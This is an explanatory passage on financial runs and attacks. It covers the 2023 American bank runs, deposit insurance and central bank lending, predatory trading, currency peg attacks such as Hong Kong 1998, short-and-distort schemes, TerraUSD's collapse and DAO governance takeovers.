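The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served American technology firms and their investors, is much better measured than the two European cases, though nobody has shown that anyone planned it. According to the Federal Reserve's review, SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Interest rates then rose, which reduced the value of its long-term investments. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The actual and expected withdrawals over those two days equalled about two thirds of the bank's 2021 assets, whereas DSB's savers took eleven days to withdraw a seventh of its deposits.

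*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) uses confidential records of payments between American banks to identify which other banks suffered runs. It counts a run when a bank's daily net outflow was more than five standard deviations above that bank's norm over the previous year. Of 663 banks, 22 had a run between 9 and 14 March, while only SVB and Signature Bank failed in those days. Some of the 22 lost 10 per cent of their assets in a single day.

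Few depositors took part in these runs. The value of the payments these banks sent rose about threefold, but the number of payments rose by only about 20 per cent. At Signature, 1,600 withdrawals removed $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. Smaller transfers, such as those of households, go through a separate system, where almost nothing unusual happened. Cipriani and colleagues add in a June 2026 revision that the money went partly to the largest banks and partly out of the banking system.

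A bank with a deposit base like this is a more promising target than a retail bank for someone who wants to start a run, because withdrawals by a few hundred finance directors may be enough. But it is also easier for the bank to reach so few depositors by phone.

### What talk caused and what losses caused

Real financial weakness partly explains the bank runs of March 2023. Banks were more likely to suffer a run if they had less capital, more uninsured deposits, or uninsured deposits concentrated among fewer customers. But Cipriani and colleagues also found many banks that looked worse on these measures and had no run. A stock market listing strongly predicted a run, which suggests that a publicly visible fall in the share price helped depositors to coordinate. Most of the money withdrawn on 10 March left after the announcement that SVB had failed.

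Social media added to this, though probably less than a leading congressman suggested at the time when he spoke of a "Twitter-fuelled bank run". *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the crisis. In the August 2025 revision, the shares of heavily discussed banks fell 4.3 percentage points more than those of others during the run. The June 2023 version had put the difference at 6.6 points. Heavily discussed banks also lost more deposits when they had the classic weaknesses. Attention amplified these risks, especially when users retweeted widely, but negative tweets did not.

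Share prices are an imperfect guide to runs, however. Of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than a fifth of their value, the payment data showed runs at only nine.

Gam and colleagues looked for the same effect in calmer times, using deposits at listed American banks from 2009 to 2022. When profits fell, banks lost non-core deposits, which are mainly large or brokered sums. This response was 74 per cent stronger among the third of banks tweeted about most than among the third tweeted about least. The effect of this attention was more than three times as large as that of negative sentiment. Attention made no difference when profits were better than normal, and it made no difference to core deposits, most of which are insured or slow to move.

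Twitter users may write more about banks that are fragile for other reasons, so Gam and colleagues matched similar banks and also studied the doubling of Twitter's character limit in November 2017. After the change, banks that had previously attracted little discussion received more tweets, and their deposits became more sensitive to profits.

These studies suggest that talk amplifies the effect of a bank's weakness, so it has little effect on a healthy bank. The only direct breakdown of withdrawals by cause comes from a study of a large Greek bank by Artavanis and colleagues, cited by Gam and colleagues. It attributes two thirds of withdrawals to the bank's worsening condition and one third to the expectation that others would withdraw. One bank is too little to generalise from, but that third can still be what pushes a bank past its threshold.

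A quick run requires fast payments as well as fast communication, and fast payments existed before Twitter. Cipriani and colleagues cite the argument that electronic wire transfers have made large, quick runs possible since at least the run on Continental Illinois in 1984.

### Deposit insurance

Depositors gain nothing by being first in the queue if they are guaranteed their money back. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the government is better placed than a bank to give this guarantee. A bank has to pay each person without knowing how many more will come, whereas a government can count the withdrawals and then set a tax to cover them. A private insurer would need large reserves to be credible. If normal withdrawals are predictable and depositors believe the government's guarantee, there is no run and the guarantee costs nothing.

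Insured depositors tend to stay. Cipriani and colleagues summarise a study by Iyer and Puri, which used detailed data from a failed bank and found that depositors were more likely to run if they were uninsured, were close to the insurance limit, or had weak ties to the bank. Household payments stayed quiet in March 2023, which fits this pattern. But insurance did little for the depositors who mattered most that week, since the average withdrawal from Signature was 46 times the American limit of $250,000.

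The European cases are harder to explain, because ordinary savers ran even though insurance covered the first €100,000. Most of them risked a delay rather than a loss. DSB's customers lost access to their accounts on 12 October, and the finance minister promised that insured savers would have their money by Christmas. A household with a mortgage payment due in November has a reason to avoid that wait. In Bulgaria, people could see that the other bank's customers were still locked out, and parliament later debated whether to cover those deposits up to the limit or in full. Insurance that pays within days should therefore prevent more runs than insurance with the same limit that pays after months.

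### Central bank lending

A bank that can borrow against its loans does not have to sell them at a loss. Suppose the bank in the example borrows from the central bank at 5 per cent instead of selling loans at 0.75. Each withdrawal after the 20th then costs it 1.05 at maturity instead of 1.47. Even if all the remaining depositors withdrew, it would owe the central bank 84 and collect 88 on its loans, so the threshold disappears.

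This depends on how much the central bank will lend against each loan and on whether the loans are good. If it lends only 0.75 per loan, the bank can pay 80 depositors and the last 20 must wait, although the loans will eventually bring in enough to pay them in full. If the loans will repay only 0.95 each, the bank can't meet its debts even when nobody runs, and lending to it only shifts losses from depositors to the central bank.

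DSB ran into both problems. On 5 October, the Dutch central bank cut the value it would accept for the loans DSB had pledged as collateral from €1.875 billion to €1 billion, because customers' claims had made their worth uncertain. DSB could then borrow another €204 million against them. The central bank also offered €200 million in emergency credit, which it could double. Together, the €404 million equalled four days of withdrawals at the pace of 2 October. The committee thought the cut was justified but criticised its timing and secrecy. Nobody told the banks planning the rescue about it, and for several days they could not understand why DSB's position had suddenly worsened.

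In March 2023, borrowing worked much better. The median bank that suffered a run lost deposits worth 4.0 per cent of its assets and borrowed another 4.5 per cent, so it ended with more cash. Cipriani and colleagues found no significant sales of securities. All of these banks borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders, and some also borrowed from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve had just created a programme that lent against securities at face value rather than their lower market price. But 93 per cent of its emergency lending on 15 March came through its ordinary lending facility, so the new programme can't be why banks survived the first days.

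By the end of June, the average surviving bank had recovered its lost deposits, though it paid much higher interest on them. That average excludes banks whose borrowing only delayed their failure. First Republic Bank disclosed in late April that customers had withdrawn more than $100 billion (CBS News, *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs*), and regulators closed it on 1 May.

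Depositors also have to guess whether the central bank will lend. Diamond and Dybvig point out that doubts about its willingness can start a run, as happened in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent too little. Bulgaria's credit line was large and public. The Dutch central bank's support was secret, and its public statement stopped short of calling DSB healthy, as a statement about another bank had once done.

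### Guaranteeing every deposit

On Sunday 12 March 2023, the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, including those above the insurance limit. They did not promise to do the same for other banks, although depositors could guess that they might. On Monday, 19 banks had runs, compared with five on Friday. Payments left the banks throughout Monday rather than mostly in the morning, so they were not just orders that customers had placed over the weekend.

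The guarantee therefore did not stop large depositors from running on Monday, its first working day. The unusual outflows ended after that, but the guarantee, the new lending programme and the banks' own borrowing all came at about the same time, so the payment data can't separate their effects. Cipriani and colleagues also accept that slower runs by households might have followed without the guarantee. SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, as quoted by beSpacific.

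A guarantee limited to banks that have already failed leaves large depositors at other banks uncertain. If their bank fails, they may get everything back, but only if the authorities make the same choice again. They can avoid that uncertainty by moving their money, which takes a few minutes.

### Suspending withdrawals

A bank can also stop paying out. If the bank in the example announces that it will pay only the first 37 people who ask, the other 63 know that waiting is safe, so nobody has to hurry. In the model, a bank that knows how many people normally need their money can prevent runs completely this way, without ever having to refuse a withdrawal.

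Real banks don't know exactly how many depositors will need their money. If 45 do, eight of them can't have it, even if the bank is sound. American banks often suspended withdrawals before deposit insurance existed. This stopped runs, but people who lived through it disliked it intensely. Even so, Diamond and Dybvig cite a claim by the historians Friedman and Schwartz that the Federal Reserve may have made the runs of the 1930s worse by preventing early suspensions. The banking "holiday" that followed closed every bank for a week.

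The threat of suspending withdrawals deters runs when depositors understand it in advance. An unexpected suspension can frighten customers of other banks, as the closure of Corporate Commercial Bank probably did in Bulgaria. A breakdown can also look like a suspension. When DSB's website failed on the first day of the run, customers could not tell whether the bank was overloaded or refusing to pay. Redemption gates, which investment funds use to limit withdrawals, raise a similar problem.

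### Does protection make banks reckless?

The main objection to all this protection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with their money, so a reckless bank can attract deposits as easily as a careful one. DSB could finance long-term loans with savings partly because most savers did not need to study its accounts. Research that Cipriani and colleagues cite shows that banks losing uninsured deposits tend to replace them, partly with insured ones. In their 2026 revision, they find the same among banks that survived 2023. This keeps sound banks open through a panic, but it also keeps unsound ones open for longer.

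Emergency lending also tempts banks to take risks. Diamond and Dybvig wrote in 1983 that if banks expect a bailout when many of them get into trouble together, they will all take the same interest-rate risk. Rising interest rates weakened American banks before the bank runs of March 2023.

The usual reply is that protection should come with supervision. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged that their model left out risky lending, but they expected insurance to still be worthwhile if combined with regulation. Insurance can also protect depositors while owners and managers take losses, as SVB's shareholders did. Dybvig went further in a 2017 interview on the Olin Blog, saying that "Complete deposit insurance is better."

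The payment data are a second reason to doubt the objection that the threat of runs disciplines banks. If it did so well, runs would hit the worst banks. In 2023, runs hit weak banks more often, but they missed many that were even weaker and disproportionately hit publicly traded banks, whose share prices people could watch. Removing the threat therefore sacrifices less discipline than the objection assumes.

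But the first reply relies on supervisors, and their record in these cases is poor. The Federal Reserve admitted that it had not appreciated how serious SVB's problems were. The Dutch central bank understood DSB's problems well and pressed for changes for years, but the committee found that it was too patient and should not have granted the bank its licence in 2005 without major improvements. The case for insuring household savings is still strong, because few households could judge a bank's loans. It is weaker for companies with millions in one account, the depositors who can empty a bank in a day, because they can pay to check the bank and can spread their money across several.

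## Speculative attacks and forced selling

Unlike a depositor in a bank run, who gets back the full deposit as long as the bank has money, someone who sells shares in a hurry gets less and less for them because the selling lowers the price. This makes it hard to profit from attacking a market. A short seller who pushes a share from 100 down to 90 must eventually buy it back, and the buying pushes the price up again by about as much. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, credit this argument to an earlier paper by Jarrow.

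An attacker therefore needs investors who have to sell when the price falls, a firm that a low price would damage, or a central bank that has promised to keep buying at a fixed price.

### Margin calls and predatory trading

Suppose a fund holds shares worth 100, bought with 80 of borrowed money and 20 of its own, and its lender requires the fund's own money to cover at least a fifth of the position. If the price falls by 5 per cent, the shares are worth 95 and the fund's own money shrinks to 15, which supports a position of only 75. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand that the fund add cash or reduce its position. A fund with no spare cash has to sell shares worth 20.

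Each fall of 1 per cent forces a sale of about 4. If selling 4 lowers the price by less than 1 per cent, the selling dies out, but if it lowers the price by more, the loop gain exceeds one and a fire sale follows. Stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price drops to a set level, can start the same loop without any debt.

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2002) models what large traders do when they know that another large trader must sell. They often sell too, and buy only after the price has fallen further. In one example, two large traders each hold 8 shares at a price of 116. Every share they sell lowers the price by 1, and every share they buy raises it by 1. One trader is in distress and has to sell everything. If the other trader waited, the price would fall to 108, and the distressed trader would receive 896. If the other trader sells its 8 shares at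 the same time, the price falls to 100 and the distressed trader receives only 864. The other trader then buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, and the price recovers to 110. It ends up 32 better off than if it had waited, the same amount that the distressed trader lost because of its selling.

Jarrow's objection does not apply here because the predator profits from the victim's effect on the price rather than its own. The predator only has to know who must sell, and does not have to deceive anyone.

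Predation is profitable when the market is illiquid, meaning that large trades move the price, and when the distressed position is large compared with what others can buy. It works best with few predators, since each wants to buy back before the rest. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, if a third of the large traders are in distress, two predators drive the price 3.3 points below where it eventually settles. Six predators with the same total capacity drive it only 0.8 points below, and eighteen only 0.3. If the healthy traders have enough spare capacity, they compete to buy from the start and the price does not fall at all. In that case a distressed trader is better off announcing the sale, but otherwise it is better off hiding it.

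Predators can also create the distress. In a version of the model where traders must sell all their holdings once their wealth falls below a set level, each failure raises the wealth that the others need to survive. A shock to one of six traders can then cause three more to fail who were safe before it. But this happens only if traders expect it. If they expect only one failure, the predators sell briefly and the other three survive. A rumour about who is in trouble could therefore matter as much as the original loss.

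Brunnermeier and Pedersen offer only anecdotal evidence. They cite the official report on the 1987 stock market crash, which described institutions that sold automatically as prices fell and aggressive traders who sold in anticipation of those sales.

### Firms harmed by their own share price

Goldstein and Guembel consider a speculator who knows nothing about a firm but profits by selling its shares, because the firm's managers learn from its share price. In a simplified version, a project adds 120 to the firm's value if conditions are good and subtracts 80 if they are bad, with equal probability. On average it adds 20, so the manager plans to go ahead. A speculator learns the true conditions with probability α, and the manager knows this.

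Suppose that the speculator sells after bad news and also after no news. A manager who sees that the speculator has sold should put the probability of bad conditions at

1/(2 − α)

Cancelling is sensible once this exceeds 0.6, which happens if α is above one third. A speculator who knows nothing can therefore sell short, keep selling to lower the price further, and cause the manager to cancel a project that was worth 20 on average. The price does not recover when the speculator buys the shares back, because the firm is now worth less.

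The effect is strong when the project is not too attractive, when its outcome is very uncertain, or when the firm expects to learn much from the market. If good conditions would add 180 instead of 120, α has to exceed 0.56 before the manager cancels. The strategy does not work in reverse, because a speculator who buys without information may persuade the firm to invest in a bad project, which lowers the value of the shares just bought.

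A low price can also make it harder for a firm to raise money, so this can work even if managers don't learn from the price. Banks are especially exposed if depositors watch the share price, as they seem to have done in March 2023.

Goldstein and Guembel see their result as a justification for restricting short sales. Gao, Jiang and Lu, in *Manipulation, Panic Runs, and the Short Selling Ban*, summarise the usual reply that short selling brings negative opinions into prices and so improves decisions. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015), in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, show that feedback can also deter informed short sellers. If managers respond to a falling price by dropping a bad project, the firm's value rises and the short seller earns less, so investors with bad news may choose not to sell. Because feedback can discourage informed selling while rewarding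 uninformed selling, a restriction on all short sales would suppress some of the informed selling that is already too scarce.

### Draining a peg

A central bank that defends a currency peg uses its foreign reserves to buy its own currency at the promised rate, so speculators can sell large amounts without lowering the price. Speculators borrow the currency they sell, and the central bank can make this more expensive by raising interest rates. Suppose speculators expect a successful attack to lower the currency by 20 per cent. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, borrowing the currency for a week costs 0.2 per cent, so the attack is worthwhile if the chance of success that week is above 1 per cent. At 300 per cent a year, the chance has to be above 29 per cent. But high rates also hurt households and firms, so speculators may doubt that the authorities will keep them up for long.

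In September 1992, speculators doubted that Britain would keep defending its currency peg. The government had promised to keep sterling above about 2.78 German marks, but the country was in recession and many homeowners had variable-rate mortgages, so raising interest rates to support the currency would hurt them. On 16 September, the Bank of England spent billions from its reserves buying sterling, while the government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 per cent and announced a rise to 15 per cent for the next day. Traders kept selling, and the government gave up the peg that evening. George Soros's fund made about $1 billion by betting against sterling.

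### Hong Kong, August 1998

Hong Kong's peg to the US dollar has an automatic defence. When people sell Hong Kong dollars to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the supply of money shrinks and interest rates rise. The HKMA's *Coping with Financial Turmoil* (1998) describes how this worked in October 1997, when the overnight rate reached nearly 300 per cent. Speculators who had to borrow at such rates took heavy losses and gave up. But share prices also plunged, and critics blamed the HKMA for relying on interest rates alone.

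Joseph Yam, the HKMA's chief executive, said that the speculators had raised HK$30 billion through short-term bond issues before their August 1998 attack, so they no longer had to borrow during it, The Independent reported. They had also sold futures on the Hang Seng index of Hong Kong shares, betting that the index would fall. Selling the currency would raise interest rates, which would lower share prices and make the futures profitable. Officials called this strategy the "double play".

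It was attractive because the possible gain far exceeded the interest. In round numbers, interest on HK$30 billion at 5 per cent a year comes to HK$4 million a day. A short position in 80,000 index futures, at HK$50 per point, gains HK$4 billion if the index falls by 1,000 points, enough to pay that interest for almost 1,000 days. The high interest rates that had defeated the speculators in 1997 would now make them money. If the authorities abandoned the peg instead, the speculators would profit on the currency, according to the bookseller Bokus's summary of Charles Goodhart's book on the episode.

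On 14 August, the government began buying shares and index futures. Six days later, Yam (1998) explained in *Why We Intervened* that the aim was to deter people from manipulating the currency to profit from their futures positions. The intervention culminated on 28 August, when the August futures settled. *Financial and Monetary Affairs* reports heavy selling, a record HK$79 billion of share trading and an overnight interest rate that touched 24 per cent. According to *Hard Lessons and Radical Reforms*, the government spent HK$118.1 billion in all.

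The peg held. In September, the HKMA changed the currency system's rules to make it harder to manipulate, and interest rates moved closer to American ones later in the year. The HKMA's annual report partly credits a calmer world economy. The HKMA's *The wicked month of August* (2000) reports that by August 2000 the authorities had recovered HK$72.5 billion and still held shares worth about HK$175 billion. They had therefore more than doubled their money.

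Critics thought the government should not have bought shares. Webb-site's *Our letter on the Government's market intervention* (1998) accepts that the peg deserved protection but argues that hedge funds profit only when they judge share values correctly. It also points out that the government had not intervened when a bubble made shares too expensive. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999) notes that the market had already lost more than half its value in a year after that bubble burst, and that what counts as manipulation depends on who is describing it.

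In *Defending Hong Kong's Monetary Stability* (1998), Yam called the controversy over the intervention understandable, given Hong Kong's tradition of leaving markets alone. Liew and Wu surveyed currency traders in Hong Kong for *Not All Currency Traders Believe in Unfettered Free Markets* and found more support for the intervention than they had expected.

The profit weakens the critics' claim that the funds had priced shares correctly, but it does not prove that the intervention was necessary. Donald Tsang, then financial secretary, later said that his only alternatives were to control the movement of foreign exchange or to abandon the peg. The South China Morning Post's *Take the praise for boldness* questions whether he had to act. Nobody knows what would have happened in August 1998 without the purchases. The authorities were also lucky that Russia defaulted on its debt three days after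 they started buying, because the default caused heavy losses at many hedge funds and left them less able to continue. The better argument for intervening is that the attackers had begun to profit from the usual defence. But the September reforms addressed that problem without any share purchases, so earlier reform might have made the purchases unnecessary.

### Anonymous reports and short positions

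Speculators can also push a share price down through a "short and distort" scheme, in which they bet against a company, publish false claims about it and close the bet before the truth comes out. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) looked for signs of this in 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on mid-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017. The companies' share prices fell and then sharply recovered, and Mitts estimates the resulting mispricing at more than $20.1 billion. That averages about $12 million per attack, or 0.6 per cent of the value of a $2 billion company.

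*Short and Distort* (2018), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that Columbia law professor Mitts compared pseudonymous articles with similar ones published under real names. He found unusual trading in put options, which gain value when a share falls, around the pseudonymous articles. Reuters' *Short & distort?* reports that "extraordinary" options trading preceded 86 per cent of them. Mitts argues that authors can keep doing this because a pseudonym is easy to replace once readers stop trusting it.

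This is good evidence that somebody expected the articles to lower prices, but weaker evidence that the articles were false, because an author who had found a real fraud would also buy put options. Prices may also partly recover because investors overreacted to a report that was mostly right. *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022) goes further and argues that Mitts's data show investors mostly judged the articles correct and that the authors' trades did not drive the price declines. Block is a professional short seller with an obvious interest in this conclusion. Mitts has been close to the other side of the dispute. The Japan Times (2022) reports that weeks after publishing his analysis, he contacted Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had plunged after an anonymous post questioned its solvency. The post's author later admitted that important statements in it were wrong.

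Other anonymous reports have been right. In January 2020, Block's firm released one that accused the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee of inventing sales. Luckin denied it, but two months later disclosed that an internal investigation had found about $300 million in fabricated sales. Karpoff and Lou's *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010) studied American companies that regulators penalised for misstating their accounts, and found that short selling of their shares rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct. Mitts's results therefore support investigating authors who trade around false reports much more than treating short sellers in general as attackers.

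### TerraUSD, May 2022

TerraUSD (UST) was a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Holders could always swap one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, another token from the same company, Terraform Labs. UST relied on this swap rather than on a reserve of dollars like those behind most large stablecoins. If many holders swapped at once, the new LUNA would lower LUNA's price, so each later swap would create even more of it. In May 2022, this loop increased the supply of LUNA from less than a billion to 5.89 trillion in a few days, and both tokens became almost worthless.

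Many people blamed the run on a single attacker. Liu, Makarov and Schoar tested this idea in *Anatomy of a Run*, using transaction records. On 7 May, two large accounts withdrew about 375 million UST from Anchor, a lending service that paid depositors 19.5 per cent a year. That evening, in a planned move, Terraform took 150 million UST out of an important trading pool. Minutes later, one of the two accounts withdrew a final 85 million UST and sold it in one transaction, which pushed the price 0.8 per cent below a dollar. The other account, which had had its tokens ready to sell since around noon, then sold 150 million UST, and the gap grew to 2.5 per cent. Terraform's buying narrowed the gap to 0.5 per cent for the rest of the day.

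Liu and colleagues think manipulation by a single party is unlikely, although the two accounts' withdrawal of only about 3 per cent of Anchor's deposits seemed to have an enormous effect. Other large depositors had started leaving around noon, and departures from Anchor had been rising since April. By then, Anchor's high interest rates required a subsidy of $6 million a day. On the evening of 9 May, the total value of LUNA fell to that of all the UST it was supposed to support, and UST dropped to 75 cents, even though Terraform and an affiliated foundation spent about $2.5 billion defending the two tokens. Kurovskiy and Rostova also used transaction data in *How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (2023), and they blame flaws in UST's design.

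UST had survived a similar scare in May 2021, when much less of it was in circulation. According to an American regulator's lawsuit, the trading firm Jump Trading helped restore the price by buying UST. Other investors did not know this and apparently took the recovery as a sign that the system was stable. Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims* reports that Jump must face most of the claims in a proposed class action by investors, who accuse it of manipulating the market before the collapse.

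Blockchain records show which account sold first, but not why it sold or whether its owner had a bet against UST elsewhere. The second account's preparations could have been for a planned attack, or those of a worried investor who wanted to be ready to sell. Liu and colleagues note allegations that the first account belonged to the trading firm Jane Street.

In February 2026, the administrator winding up Terraform sued Jane Street, alleging that it had used inside information to trade in ways that "hastened the collapse", as Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Sued for Insider Trading by Terraform Administrator* (2026) reports. Jane Street denies this. It says it sold its 85 million UST ten minutes after the alleged inside information became publicly visible, and started betting against the tokens only the next day (DL News' *Jane Street dismisses insider trading allegations over role in $40bn Terra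 collapse*). In June, the administrator was still opposing dismissal of the case (Law360's *Snyder v. Jane Street Group, LLC et al*, 2026). A win for the administrator would show that a well-informed firm got out early and perhaps sped up the collapse, but not that UST would otherwise have survived. Terraform's co-founder, Do Kwon, pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 15-year prison sentence, according to Bloomberg Law.

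Everyone could see the large holders leaving, but this mainly helped those best able to react. Accounts with more than 10 million UST lost 26 per cent on average, while those with less than 1,000 lost 76 per cent. Some small depositors bought more as the price fell.

### The liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply. Over the next day, exchanges closed out about $19 billion of positions that traders had financed with borrowed money. Exchanges do this automatically when a trader's collateral no longer covers the risk. It works like a margin call, except that the trader has no time to find cash.

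Suspicion focused on Binance, the largest exchange. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there but stayed close to a dollar in its main markets. Binance was using its own market prices to value USDe as collateral, so the fall wiped out traders who had posted it. Binance later compensated users. It had already announced a change to this method, but the change had not yet taken effect, and some traders argued that an attacker had deliberately exploited the delay. They pointed out that someone had placed a very large bet against bitcoin shortly before the tariff announcement.

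The owner of that bet may have known about the announcement in advance or just been lucky, but the bet does not show that they pushed down USDe. The tariff news is enough to explain the first fall, and the automatic sales can explain much of what followed. To show that someone attacked Binance's collateral rules, investigators would need to link the accounts that sold USDe there to positions that gained from the liquidations. Public prices can't reveal such a link, but Binance's internal records could.

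### Why coordinated attacks fail

An attack on a peg or a company needs many participants, but each would rather let the others pay for it, as in Cheung and Friedman's experiment. Predatory traders are tempted instead to stop selling too soon. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, they would earn the most if they all kept selling until the victim had finished selling. But each can gain by buying back slightly before the others, so any agreement to keep selling collapses unless they can watch one another and punish anyone who breaks it.

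Holding the position can also become too expensive before the target gives way. The speculators who attacked Hong Kong in October 1997 ran into this problem, so in 1998 they raised money in advance.

Short sellers face a further danger because a short position grows as it loses money, whereas an ordinary investor's position shrinks. Someone who sells a borrowed share at 20 can gain at most 20, but loses 80 if the price rises to 100. The lender then wants more collateral, and short sellers who cannot provide it must buy the share back, which raises the price for other short sellers. In this process, called a short squeeze, forced buying raises prices just as forced selling lowers them in a fire sale.

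By January 2021, short sellers had borrowed and sold more shares of GameStop, a struggling American video game retailer, than were available for public trading. This was possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. Users of the online forum Reddit noticed and urged one another to buy. The price rose from under $20 at the start of the month to a peak of $483 on 28 January. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet against GameStop, lost about half its value that month.

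GameStop's short sellers were so numerous and visible that anyone could work out that a rising price would force them to buy shares. But staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that these purchases were only a small part of all buying, and that the price stayed high after the short sellers had covered their positions. Most of the rise came from people who wanted to own the shares. On 28 January 2021, several brokers stopped customers from buying more, partly because the clearing house that settles trades had demanded much more collateral from the brokers. Three weeks later, the price had fallen to about $40. Like any group of attackers, the Reddit users could each gain by selling before the others. Those who held on longest or bought near the peak lost most of their money.

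## Vote takeovers of decentralized organizations and their defences

People who attack a currency or squeeze short sellers depend on others, who may desert them. But a single buyer can take over an online organization if its members vote with tokens that anyone can buy and most of them don't vote. On 6 July 2026, someone who had spent about $4.4 million on votes in BonkDAO used them to move about $21.2 million out of its treasury, according to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026).

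BonkDAO is a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Token holders run it by voting, and their decisions are carried out by software on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together.

### From proposal to execution

Most DAOs give each token one vote. Anyone with enough tokens can submit a proposal, which includes the instructions the software will run if the proposal passes. After a delay, the software records how many tokens each account holds, and this snapshot fixes everyone's voting power. Voting then lasts several days. A proposal passes if a majority supports it and it reaches the quorum, a minimum number of votes. Many DAOs then wait again before the software carries out the proposal, which can transfer money, create new tokens or rewrite the DAO's own rules. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that DAOs hold more than $30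 billion.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the software and documents of 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half of them vote on the blockchain, as described above. The other half vote on a website, which is free for voters. Nearly all of the DAOs in this second group rely on a few trusted people to carry out the result. Those people can block a malicious proposal by refusing to execute it, but they can also block an honest one.

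Many DAOs also require holders to delegate their tokens, either to themselves or to a representative, before a vote starts. Holders who miss that deadline can't use their tokens to vote against a proposal they want to stop.

### When a takeover pays

A takeover pays when

V > n × c

V is the value the attacker can extract by passing a proposal. The number of votes the attacker needs, n, is the larger of the quorum and the number of votes opponents cast. The net cost of each vote, c, is the price of a token minus what the attacker can sell it for afterwards, plus interest and fees.

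Suppose a DAO has issued 10 million tokens worth $1 each, has a quorum of 400,000 votes, and holds $1 million in other currencies. The attacker expects news of the theft to lower the tokens' resale price to 50 cents, so c is $0.50.

| Share of all tokens that vote against | Votes the attacker needs | Loss on buying and reselling them | Profit from taking $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 million | $2 million | −$1 million |
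| 20% | 2 million | $1 million | 0 |
| 5% | 500,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| 1% | 400,000 (the quorum) | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The threshold is 20 per cent. An attacker only has to outvote the people who take part, so the DAO can be vulnerable even though half of all its tokens cost five times what the treasury holds.

Few token holders vote. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured in March 2024, an average of 5 per cent of all tokens were used in recent votes. Voting on a blockchain requires a fee, and a small holder's vote rarely changes the result. Members also have less reason to vote against a bad proposal if they expect others to do so, which is the opposite of the strategic complementarity that drives a bank run.

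A DAO can drift towards the threshold without anyone attacking it. When members lose interest, turnout and the token's price fall, while the treasury's other assets keep their value. At the DAO Ampleforth, these assets were worth about five times as much as all the delegated tokens. In six DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than everyone together had delegated, so its owner could have taken over without buying any.

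Buying enough votes can still be difficult. For all 26 DAOs, fewer tokens were available on Uniswap, the largest decentralized exchange, than had been delegated. But this comparison leaves out centralized exchanges, where the buyers at Compound and BonkDAO got most of their votes.

### Four takeovers, 2020 to 2024

Steem is a social media blockchain whose token holders elect 20 "witnesses" to run it. In February 2020, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun acquired 30 per cent of the tokens, and the witnesses froze his tokens for fear that he would use them to take control. In early March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex helped Sun replace the witnesses by voting with tokens their customers had deposited. Each holder could cast a full-weight vote for each of up to 30 candidates, so a narrow majority could fill every seat.

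These extra votes cost Sun almost nothing, and the exchanges' customers bore the risk. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after protests, but Sun eventually won. Many users moved to Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded his tokens. Hive later added a safeguard that Steem had lacked, which makes newly committed tokens wait 30 days before they can vote.

Build Finance was a small investment DAO. On 9 February 2022, someone proposed to take control of its token creation. Members noticed on Discord and voted the proposal down. The next day, the attacker moved the tokens to a different account and tried again, and the proposal passed unnoticed. The attacker then created more than a billion new tokens and sold them to the exchange pools where people traded them. The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022) gives the project's own estimate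 of the loss, while the security firm Beosin (2022) put the attacker's profit at $1.12 million.

Build Finance had a low voting threshold, no one with a veto and no reliable way to alert its members. The takeover vote was a tipping point as well as a theft, because it gave the attacker self-reinforcing control. Whoever can create tokens can win every later vote, so the damage was hard to reverse.

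An attacker took over Beanstalk, a stablecoin issuer, using a flash loan, a blockchain loan that needs no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. Beanstalk's rules let a two-thirds majority execute an emergency proposal once it was a day old. The attacker submitted one, describing it as a donation to Ukraine. On 17 April 2022, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain enough votes, passed the proposal, emptied the protocol and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The damage was about $182 million, and the attacker kept about $76 million. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Security and Liquidity* that nobody could inspect the decisive code during the one-day wait because the attacker had not yet published it.

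A flash loan reduces c to little more than a fee, so high turnout offers no protection. Beanstalk counted votes at the moment of voting and executed the result immediately. It could have learned from MakerDAO, which added safeguards after a company used a flash loan in October 2020 to speed up its own proposal there.

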